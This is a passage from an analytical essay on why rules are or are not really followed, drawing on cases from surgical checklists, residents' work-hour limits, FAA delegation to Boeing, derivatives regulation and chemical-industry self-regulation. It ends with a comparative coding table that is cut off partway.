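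Critics within the specialty objected that nobody had shown the monitors saved lives. John Eichhorn, who had led the Harvard committee, looked for evidence in about a million operations on relatively healthy patients between 1976 and 1988. He found 11 serious accidents caused by anaesthesia alone, ten of them before the standards. But about three-quarters of the operations also took place before the standards, so even if the standards had made no difference, there was about a 20% chance that one accident or none would have happened after them.

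Danish researchers later randomly assigned more than 20,000 patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. The oximeters revealed many more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and complications were about the same in both groups. The trial was too small to rule out a reduction in deaths from anaesthesia. If one patient in 10,000 dies from anaesthesia, a trial would need nearly half a million patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

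Anaesthesia almost certainly became safer, since malpractice claims for severe injury declined as well as deaths. But the drop in deaths was probably much smaller than the often-quoted fall from one in 5,000 operations to one in 200,000 or fewer. The second figure comes from studies like Eichhorn's, which counted five deaths among a million healthy patients. Robert Lagasse reviewed deaths among patients of all kinds at two hospital systems in the 1990s and attributed about one death per 13,000 operations to anaesthesia. New drugs and better training came in at the same time as the standards, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the standards caused.

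### A checklist on the wall

Surgeons in many countries have had to adopt a 19-item checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The team pauses before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, allergies and expected blood loss. The checklist takes a few minutes.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted one.

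| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Support | A local leader, training and visits from the researchers | No required team training, though 97 hospitals reported a special programme |
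| Evidence of use | Records of six safety steps for each patient | Hospitals' own reports, at least 98% after June 2010 |

The pilot's results were impressive, but it had no comparison group, and teams may have worked more carefully because researchers were tracking their outcomes. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the poorer countries, where the rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. It is also unclear how the checklist helped. Teams took all six measured safety steps for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. But at one hospital in a rich country, the figure was 94% both times, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better conversations within teams or the researchers' attention might explain that drop.

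Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small, especially as many of the operations were eye surgery and other procedures that almost nobody dies from. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it did rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the pilot. Its results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. Even among patients who stayed in hospital, who faced greater risks, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. A modest benefit would still matter, since the overall drop of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would save about 250 lives a year in Ontario.

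Gawande also thought the researchers had looked too soon, because they counted deaths from the fourth to the sixth month after each hospital started. In American veterans' hospitals, where whole teams received training, deaths began to fall only after three months and then kept falling. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results with shorter and longer periods.

His most convincing objection was that many teams were probably not using the checklist. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, agreed. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he wrote that the checklist likely failed because it "was not actually used" and that "gaming the system is universal". Nobody had watched the operations in Ontario, so this was an inference from other places.

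### Why the records say 89% and the video says 47%

Reported use of the surgical checklist differs from real use because ticking the box is much easier than doing the check. In Ontario, a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating theatre, decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the government then published each hospital's completion rate. A nurse who recorded a failure would have been reporting on the surgeon and making the hospital look bad.

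*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared electronic checklist records with video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. The pause before the first cut typically lasted about 40 seconds, and teams skipped the final check in nine operations. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so they missed any silent checks. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, so ordinary practice may be worse.

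Observers saw similar behaviour in Britain, where the checklist was also mandatory. According to *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of 294 operations but covered every item in only about half of those. They attempted the final check in 9%. According to the study, the final check did not fit normal working habits, so the rule was as much at fault as the surgeons. Experienced surgeons may be the hardest to persuade. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, describe a Belgian study of 212 blood vessel procedures in which surgeons with more experience were less likely to complete the list.

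Patients seem to do better when teams actually use a safety checklist. At a Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than a quarter of the earlier odds of dying, while patients with an incomplete checklist did no better than before. This comparison can mislead, because teams probably skip items more often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

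Scotland offers better evidence that support matters. Its hospitals introduced the checklist over several years, appointed a local champion at each site, and continued to check how teams used it. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports a 36.6% relative reduction in surgical deaths there, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But the checklist was only part of a national safety programme, so the reduction can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

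*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of the debate over the evidence. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that volunteered for a training programme and finished it, but did not fall significantly across the state. Urbach and Dimick argued that these hospitals were already more likely to improve. They added that modern hospitals already required most items on the list, and that the only published randomised trial had found no significant fall in deaths. Haynes and Gawande replied that even motivated teams need a tool. Urbach and Dimick still wanted surgeons to use the checklist, because it improves teamwork and gives nurses more of a say. They objected to the claim that it halves deaths, and the evidence supports them on that.

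### Eighty hours a week

American surgical residents (trainee surgeons) traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. In July 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which approves training programmes, limited all residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. They could work at most 30 hours at a stretch and had to have one day in seven off. Medical organisations had a large say in the council, and the federal government had left the matter to it instead of passing a law, but for an individual hospital the limits were an outside rule. A programme that repeatedly violated them could lose its accreditation (Maloney, Antommaria and colleagues, 2012, *Factors associated with intern noncompliance*).

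The council reported that only 5.0% of programmes broke the rules in the first year. Landrigan, Barger and colleagues got a very different result in *Interns’ Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits* by asking interns (first-year residents) about their hours every month, without mentioning the rules. Of 1,278 interns, 83.6% reported hours that broke the rules in at least one month, and 43% reported a month averaging more than 80 hours a week.

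According to Inside Higher Ed, the council objected that it had confidential answers from more than 100,000 residents, while the interns had volunteered for the survey. It also accused the researchers of "zero tolerance", because one intern's long month was enough to count a whole hospital as a violator. Both points are fair. Only 6.8% of the interns the researchers tried to contact took part, and tired interns may have been keener to complain. But the stricter definition cannot explain the whole gap, since only 3.3% of the residents in the council's own survey reported breaking the 80-hour limit. Interns may work longer hours than other residents, but they also had a reason to be less frank with the council, because their own training would suffer if their programme lost its accreditation.

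The rule had some effect. Average weekly hours fell from 70.7 to 66.6, and interns slept 22 minutes more a night. The share of months with a violation fell during the year from 49% to 38%. Compliance was better where the law backed the limits. Interns reported shifts of more than 30 hours at 37.5% of hospitals in New York and Puerto Rico, the only places with such laws, and at 84.1% elsewhere. South Korea passed a law on residents' hours in 2015. *Changes in the working conditions and learning environment of medical residents* reports that interns' average week there fell from 114 hours in 2016 to 88 in 2019, although nearly a quarter of trainees still worked more than 36 hours at a stretch.

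### Two hospitals, one rule

The law cannot explain why hospitals under the same rule responded differently. For *Operating Room* (2009), Kellogg spent 15 months observing surgeons at two similar American teaching hospitals, which she called Advent and Bayshore. Managers at both wanted to comply and set up similar programmes to let residents go home. By the end of the study, residents' daily practice had changed at Advent but not at Bayshore.

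To use the programmes, a junior resident had to hand over patients and leave while more senior surgeons expected them to stay. Many of those surgeons believed that long hours taught people to put the patient first and to cope with anything. Some residents agreed. MIT News quotes Kellogg as saying that many trainees did not want shorter hours, even though they often fell asleep while she was observing them. Opponents also described the reform as "feminine", which made it embarrassing to support. *Making the Cut*, a companion paper, describes how opponents used differences in status to divide the reformers.

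In her account, the important difference was that reformers at Advent had what she calls "relational spaces", settings where interns, senior residents and sympathetic surgeons could talk away from the people defending the old system. An intern who wanted to leave on time needed a senior resident who would accept the handover and defend it. In these conversations they worked out who would do what, and found that they had allies. Bayshore's reformers lacked such settings, and the old habits persisted.

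Kellogg's comparison is unusually good because she began watching before the programmes started and included a hospital that failed to change. However, she looked for the explanation after she knew the outcomes, and two hospitals can differ in many ways that nobody records. Her book, *Challenging Operations*, adds only one more hospital, for a total of three, two of which failed to change. She also overstates how common symbolic compliance was, because she takes the intern survey to mean that 67% of hospitals complied only ceremonially in surgery. The survey counted a surgical programme as breaking the 80-hour limit if even one intern exceeded it in one month.

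The surgeons who resisted were partly right about the details of the rules. They had warned that shorter shifts would interrupt training and lead to more handovers, when doctors can lose important information. In a trial reported in 2016, researchers randomly assigned 117 American surgery programmes to keep or drop the limits on shift length, while both groups kept the 80-hour week. Patients did about equally well in both groups. The council then relaxed its rules on interns' shifts, which it had tightened in 2011. But the trial did not support the old weeks of 100 hours or more. *What Is Known* (2016), a review of 30 influential articles, found that the research supported limits on hours, particularly weekly ones.

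## When does a regulator's reliance on experts become capture?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works closely with an institute that the utilities run, partly because few outsiders know reactors as well as the operators do. Aircraft and finance regulators likewise need engineers and traders to explain the work, and most people who can explain it work for the companies being regulated. This reliance is often ordinary cooperation. In the 1970s, for example, NIH relied on molecular biologists to help write its rules, and loosened them as evidence of safety came in. But regulated groups can also bend the rules to their own interests, and such capture is much harder to prove than to allege.

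### What would prove capture

Democracy Journal's *Getting Regulation Right* (2015) reports the political scientist Philip Wallach's objection that calling a regulator captured lets people avoid explaining why its policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of the industry.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that scholars had also alleged capture too easily. Some assumed that if large companies gained from a rule, they must have arranged it. But almost every rule redistributes money, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. Others relied on suggestive documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law creating the railways' regulator, because the regulator would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it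 shows only what Olney expected.

Carpenter and Moss think anyone alleging capture should have to do three things: define the public interest clearly enough for critics to dispute the definition, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and give evidence that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

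In the earlier example, chemists filled a committee and exempted anyone handling less than five litres of solvent from wearing a lab coat. The public interest here is fewer burns, so policy moved away from it if people now get burned while handling four litres. To show capture, an accuser would also need evidence, such as the committee's emails, that the chemists wanted the threshold to save themselves trouble and not because they believed small quantities were safe.

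Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. Early theorists such as the economist George Stigler expected companies to seek rules that kept out competitors. Many recent accusations instead concern what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a mathematical model in which a regulator open to some industry influence can produce better rules.

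The test for capture is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases. They think the best-documented American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry until Congress abolished the board. Even in that case, they consider the industry's part in the policy unproven.

### The revolving door

People who move between a regulator and the industry it oversees, through what critics call the revolving door, attract the most suspicion. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) tested this suspicion on Australian nursing home inspectors and found three separate forms of capture in their attitudes. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with nursing homes' problems in meeting the standards, and some were not tough about enforcement.

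Nursing home inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Inspectors who hoped for a future job in the industry were more likely to identify and sympathise with it, but having worked there in the past did not predict this. Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers did much to explain how tough they were in practice.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency could therefore become softer without anyone being bribed or changing their mind. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's background, and that restricting movement between industry and regulator is a flawed policy. The study covered one kind of inspector in one country, so its findings may not apply to aircraft engineers or bankers.

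Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, an American study of the careers of about 1.9 million people in top corporate positions, found that one in three public companies employed a former regulator. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring one. This is a reason for concern about capture, since the former regulators may have obtained leniency, but they may also have taught the companies how to comply. The timing of the hires doesn't show which, because companies tended to hire former regulators when regulation increased or when they were fined, and they would want either kind of help then.

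### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate parts of aircraft certification to qualified private people. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades because it could not hire enough specialists to check every part itself. It used to appoint these engineers individually. Under a newer arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing has had since 2009, a manufacturer manages the employees who approve its work on the FAA's behalf.

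Boeing began seeking approval for the 737 MAX in 2012. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing originally meant MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail had to move much further, and raised the limit on tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor at a time.

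Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would react within four seconds. The software moved the tail 0.27 degrees a second, so the tail would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, and the software could then activate again.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, and that aircraft crashed too. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

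The FAA invited aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions, along with NASA, to review how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) reports that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing, and more later. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated these too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

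The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it was scattered among many documents sent to different groups. Boeing did not update some of the certification documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Someone also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training did not fully understand it. The reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have required a safer design if it had been more involved. They also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

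The FAA's own guidance was part of the problem. The four-second assumption matched the FAA's instructions for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies supporting those times, and several studies showed that ordinary pilots can take much longer.

### Was the FAA captured?

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". The report makes a strong case on two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest clearly rules out an airliner that one bad sensor can bring down. Handing over the MCAS documents also moved oversight away from the public interest and towards Boeing's, since a closer review might have delayed the aircraft. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest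 Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new.

In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But a regulator that has been deceived is not necessarily captured. The committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the rudder cables. This is better evidence of capture, but these disputes did not concern MCAS, and the managers may have sincerely disagreed with the specialists about the risk.

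The best defence of delegation is the safety record. The international reviewers noted that only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in more than ten years. They also wrote that most aviation authorities delegate, and that delegating more does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority oversees it properly. Accident rates had fallen for decades while manufacturers' engineers did much of the checking. But much of that record came before Boeing managed the delegated engineers itself, and better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also helped reduce accidents.

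Understaffing may explain the failure just as well as capture does. The reviewers thought staff shortages may have limited the FAA's involvement. Congress, which sets the agency's budget, had repeatedly urged it to delegate more. Industry had lobbied for more delegation, but legislators also wanted to save money and certify aircraft faster. It is unclear how much of the failure came from the FAA's deference to Boeing, how much from its lack of engineers and how much from Boeing's concealment.

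Boeing had to change the software before the FAA lifted its ban on 737 MAX flights in November 2020. The problems the FAA (2022) says it addressed include the software's reliance on one sensor, its repeated activation and its power over the tail. Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons" (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and the assumptions they make about pilots. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and can fine companies whose managers interfere with them. It must also check assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on certain new features.

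In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. A month later, an expert panel created under the 2020 law reported that Boeing had made its delegated engineers more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furloughs. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began letting the company issue them again in alternate weeks. The FAA therefore still delegates work to Boeing, but with more checks than before the crashes.

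### How regulators lost their fear of derivatives

Banks and companies used over-the-counter derivatives, which are private contracts, to protect themselves against changes in interest rates or currencies and to speculate. The regulators of these contracts gradually came to agree with the dealers that checking was unnecessary, rather than delegating it to the industry.

In January 1992 Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told bankers he could not understand why so many borrowers wanted to swap fixed interest payments for variable ones. He added, "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is." The speech caused a small panic. A prominent banker, Felix Rohatyn, spoke of "financial hydrogen bombs", and some commentators wanted to ban the contracts or force them onto regulated exchanges.

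*From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020) uses speeches, testimony and official reports to trace how this fear faded. In 1993 the Group of Thirty, a financial policy body, published a report that market participants had written to answer the regulators' concerns. It argued that derivatives carried the same kinds of risk as other banking, that dealers were best placed to manage those risks, and that new rules could discourage innovation. The report reassured one commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but another, Mary Schapiro, still thought nobody in the industry was responsible for the whole system. By 1994 Corrigan was a senior executive at Goldman Sachs, and he told Congress there was "far less risk today than in the past".

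The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, was less reassuring. It reported in 1994 that no comprehensive rules required dealers to manage their risks well, and that a large dealer's sudden failure could endanger other banks. But it too left firms mainly responsible for managing risk. The following year, a group of regulators and dealers published a framework for voluntary oversight.

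A series of large losses then tested this approach. Orange County, California, lost $2 billion, partly on derivatives, and the British bank Barings lost $1.4 billion and collapsed. Officials mostly blamed individual traders and poor supervision. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had borrowed $125 billion against $4.7 billion of its own money, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed organised a $3.6 billion rescue by 14 banks. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, told Congress that a fire sale that only moved money between sophisticated investors should not worry a central bank, but the rescue suggests that the New York Fed had feared something worse.

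Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, argued that over-the-counter derivatives could endanger the whole financial system and wanted to keep her agency's power over them. The other main regulators opposed her, and she left in June 1999. Her successor joined them in recommending that Congress exempt many of these contracts. Congress did so in 2000 through the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, after a vote that Lockwood gives as 377–4.

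### Can persuasion be capture?

The industry's effort to influence policy is well documented, since the Group of Thirty's report openly argued against more regulation. It is harder to show that policy moved away from the public interest. Regulators had already exempted most of these contracts before 2000, so the law mainly prevented them from reversing those exemptions. The law's supporters thought that innovation and keeping the business from moving to London served the public interest.

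The 2008 financial crisis showed that Born's opponents had underestimated the danger of derivatives. The insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay, and the government had to rescue it. But interest rate swaps, the largest part of the derivatives market, played little part in the crisis. AIG also had a federal supervisor that could have looked more closely at its business, so it is unclear how much of the damage Born's approach would have prevented.

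The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who come to see the world as the industry does. He told ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, that this is "an outcome more than a strategy". Carpenter and Moss disagree. They require the same proof of intent as for any other form of capture, so they count a change in ideas only if companies deliberately caused it for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

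Defenders argue that the regulators were sincere. They had other reasons for their views, including a general confidence in markets and the example of Japan, where restrictions on derivatives had driven trading abroad. Corrigan's change of mind after he joined Goldman Sachs looks suspicious, but he may have found the industry's new controls convincing. As Lockwood points out, nobody can know what regulators privately believed.

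But the regulators' sincerity hardly matters on Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company can capture an honest official by misleading him. It matters more whether the dealers knew they were pushing policy away from the public interest. If they thought they could control the risks, they were badly wrong but did not capture anyone. Rohatyn's warning shows that some people in finance saw the danger, but not that the dealers who lobbied against regulation did. Most people interviewed for CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* did not consider capture a persistent or harmful problem in financial regulation. However, the institute represents investment professionals, and officials who have adopted the industry's views are unlikely to think of themselves as captured.

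The evidence for capture is therefore stronger in the Boeing case, where the company admitted deception, than in the derivatives case. The remedies also differ. The FAA needed more engineers who could check Boeing's work and more information from Boeing. More information might not have changed the financial regulators' minds, because they already had an independent report warning about the collapse of a large dealer.

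## Which factors best predict real compliance?

Detection, penalties, staffing and professional belief have each helped explain some of the episodes so far, but an explanation that fits one episode may not fit the next. Studies that follow hundreds or thousands of industrial plants under similar rules are a better way to find out what holds generally. They mostly cover companies that pollute, so their results apply less directly to professions such as surgery.

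### Promises to self-regulate

Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some facilities had formally committed to self-regulation. Such a promise is easy to make, so the researchers asked when it led to better practices and compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely and also watched their competitors. This fits Chester Bowles's saying that most wartime drivers would obey as long as the cheats got caught.

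Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through on promises to self-regulate, so self-regulation was least effective at the facilities that most needed to improve. Facilities that promised without an explicit threat of sanctions were more likely to keep their word. A company that expects a penalty has an obvious reason to promise whatever the regulator wants.

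These associations may partly reflect differences between facilities, because inspectors do not choose plants at random and a company that volunteers may already have planned to improve. Short and Toffel still concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement, and the history of the chemical industry supports that conclusion.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

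The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for reducing pollution, which each company set for itself. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did.

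King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the researchers did not have to rely on what companies told the association. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members were a small share of the companies but owned about a third of the facilities, and they polluted more than similar companies when the programme began.

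From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. This gap was not statistically significant in comparisons of each company with itself over time, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. A second measure, the yearly percentage cut in total emissions, allowed a comparison with the years before the programme. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, and members only about 2 points faster. That difference remained significant in comparisons of each company with itself.

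Part of the gap may have innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, and they may already have made the easiest cuts. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by almost half, so the members did improve. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a study of 3,278 plants that adjusted for companies' choice to join, also found worse pollution results among members.

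The best evidence for the programme is its members' accident record. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year than comparable plants, depending on the statistical method, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It makes sense that a voluntary programme would do more about accidents than about emissions, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while a steady release of toxic gas mostly affects neighbours.

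### What outside auditors changed

By 2002 the programme was losing its purpose. Quality Digest reports that only 25% of its requirements still went beyond the law, down from 87% in 1988, and that critics were calling for independent oversight. The association then required members to hire outside auditors. The audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certificates every three years.

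Third-party certification was a good test of whether outside detection is enough, and the results were disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants, 821 in all, from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

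A likely reason is that the auditors checked only whether a company had a management system for setting and reviewing goals, and the programme set no limit on what the plant released. A company could therefore pass its audit and pollute as much as before. The government had also written most of the programme's requirements into law by then, so members and non-members had less room to differ.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says its members' worker safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. But members tend to be large companies, which may have had better safety records anyway.

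Responsible Care may still have achieved what its founders wanted most, which was to protect chemical companies from one another's mistakes. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. If the programme did protect companies in this way, it did so without making most of them cleaner, and it would also have reduced their reason to press one another to improve. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses a general problem with such programmes, which is that bad performers have the most to gain from joining and can then leave the work to others.

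In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that successful programmes share impartial checks on compliance and coercive power borrowed from the government or campaigning organisations. The nuclear utilities' programme had coercive power because their regulator, the NRC, could shut a plant down. The chemical companies got impartial checks in 2005, but there was still nobody who would punish them for failing.

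### Inspections, fines and neighbours

The evidence that punishment alone improves compliance is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) systematically reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect offending by companies and their staff. It calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of study. Sixteen pointed towards less offending, but only four were statistically significant.

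The table shows results from studies that measured the correlation between government action and offending at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean that more government action went with less offending, and 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Type of action | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, such as fines and prosecutions | 0.029 (11 results), not significant | 0.083 (10 results), not significant |
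| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.095 (2 results), significant | −0.061 (18 results), not significant |
| Several types together | 0.096 (5 results), significant | 0.114 (6 results), significant |

Combinations had the most consistent effect, but even the largest correlation in the table, 0.114, accounts for only about 1.3% of the differences in offending between companies. The evidence on inspections was contradictory, because eight other results, which compared groups of companies, showed a large reduction in offending.

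These figures probably understate the effect of punishment. Regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, so fined companies may look no better than others even if the fines improved their compliance. But the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, which biases the figures in the other direction.

The same team's *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) narrowed the evidence to 58 studies and again found consistent benefits only from combinations of measures. It suggested regular inspections with some education or cooperation, an approach similar to "responsive regulation", in which an agency begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if persuasion fails. John Braithwaite, the criminologist best known for responsive regulation, praised the work in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted limits in the studies behind most of its tests.

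Companies can also do more than the law requires. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington and Georgia for *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003). Pulp mills used to be among the worst water polluters. Between 1990 and 1999, British Columbia's 22 mills cut their organic pollution per ton of pulp by 91%, as permits became stricter and public pressure grew. By the end of the decade, the mills in the study generally released much less than their permits allowed.

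Large differences remained, with the three cleanest mills releasing only 23% as much organic pollution as the three dirtiest. American regulators penalised mills more often than the others did, and an official at a company with mills in both the United States and Canada complained of an American "enforcement frenzy". Yet the researchers found no consistent difference between countries or states. They attributed the remaining differences to managers' attitudes and to the "social licence", meaning the demands of neighbours and environmental campaigners. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton explain in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* that neighbours and campaigners can also strengthen the law itself by adding to enforcement and pressing for tighter permits.

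All of the mills had strict permits by then, so the study compares styles of enforcement above a firm minimum and does not show that enforcement is unimportant. The researchers also judged management style mostly from interviews, and managers at clean mills can more easily present themselves well. Social pressure also depends on the industry. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about trucking. Few people know who owns a passing lorry, whereas a pulp mill has permanent neighbours who can smell it.

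### Thirteen episodes side by side

The studies of many plants provide little evidence about hazards that experts recognise or about jurisdiction, so the professional episodes are still needed. Seven factors recur in these episodes. The codes below describe conditions while the rule was in force, and another reader might code them differently.

| Factor | Question | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Could people who did not depend on the experts find out whether they followed the rule? | Yes: routinely. Partly: sometimes, or only after an accident or a tip. No: hardly ever |
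| Sanctions | Did anyone outside the group impose a real cost on offenders? | Yes: repeatedly. Partly: rarely. No: never, as far as is known |
| Hazard | Did the experts themselves fear the harm that the rule addressed? | Yes: most did. Partly: some did, or only in some work or for a time. No: most did not |
| Jurisdiction | What happened to the experts' authority over their tasks? | Gained, kept or lost |
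| Gate | Could the enforcer withhold market access or funding? | Yes: from most of them. Partly: from some, or nobody expected it to. No: from hardly anyone |
| Shared fate | Would one member's failure badly hurt the others? | Yes, partly or no |
| Estimate | Who decided how risky the work was? | Self: the party that saved money or trouble with a low estimate. Peers: a body of fellow experts. Outside: the regulator or the text of the rule |

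| Episode | Detection | Sanctions | Hazard | Jurisdiction | Gate | Shared fate | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976–82 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Kept | Yes | Yes | Peers | Mostly internalized |
| Radioactivity log, one laboratory | Partly | No | Yes | Kept | Partly | Yes | Outside | Internalized |
| Lab coats, same laboratory | Partly | No | Partly | Kept | Partly | No | Outside | Evasion |
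| Texas software licence | Yes | No | No | Lost | No | No | Outside | Never reached most programmers |
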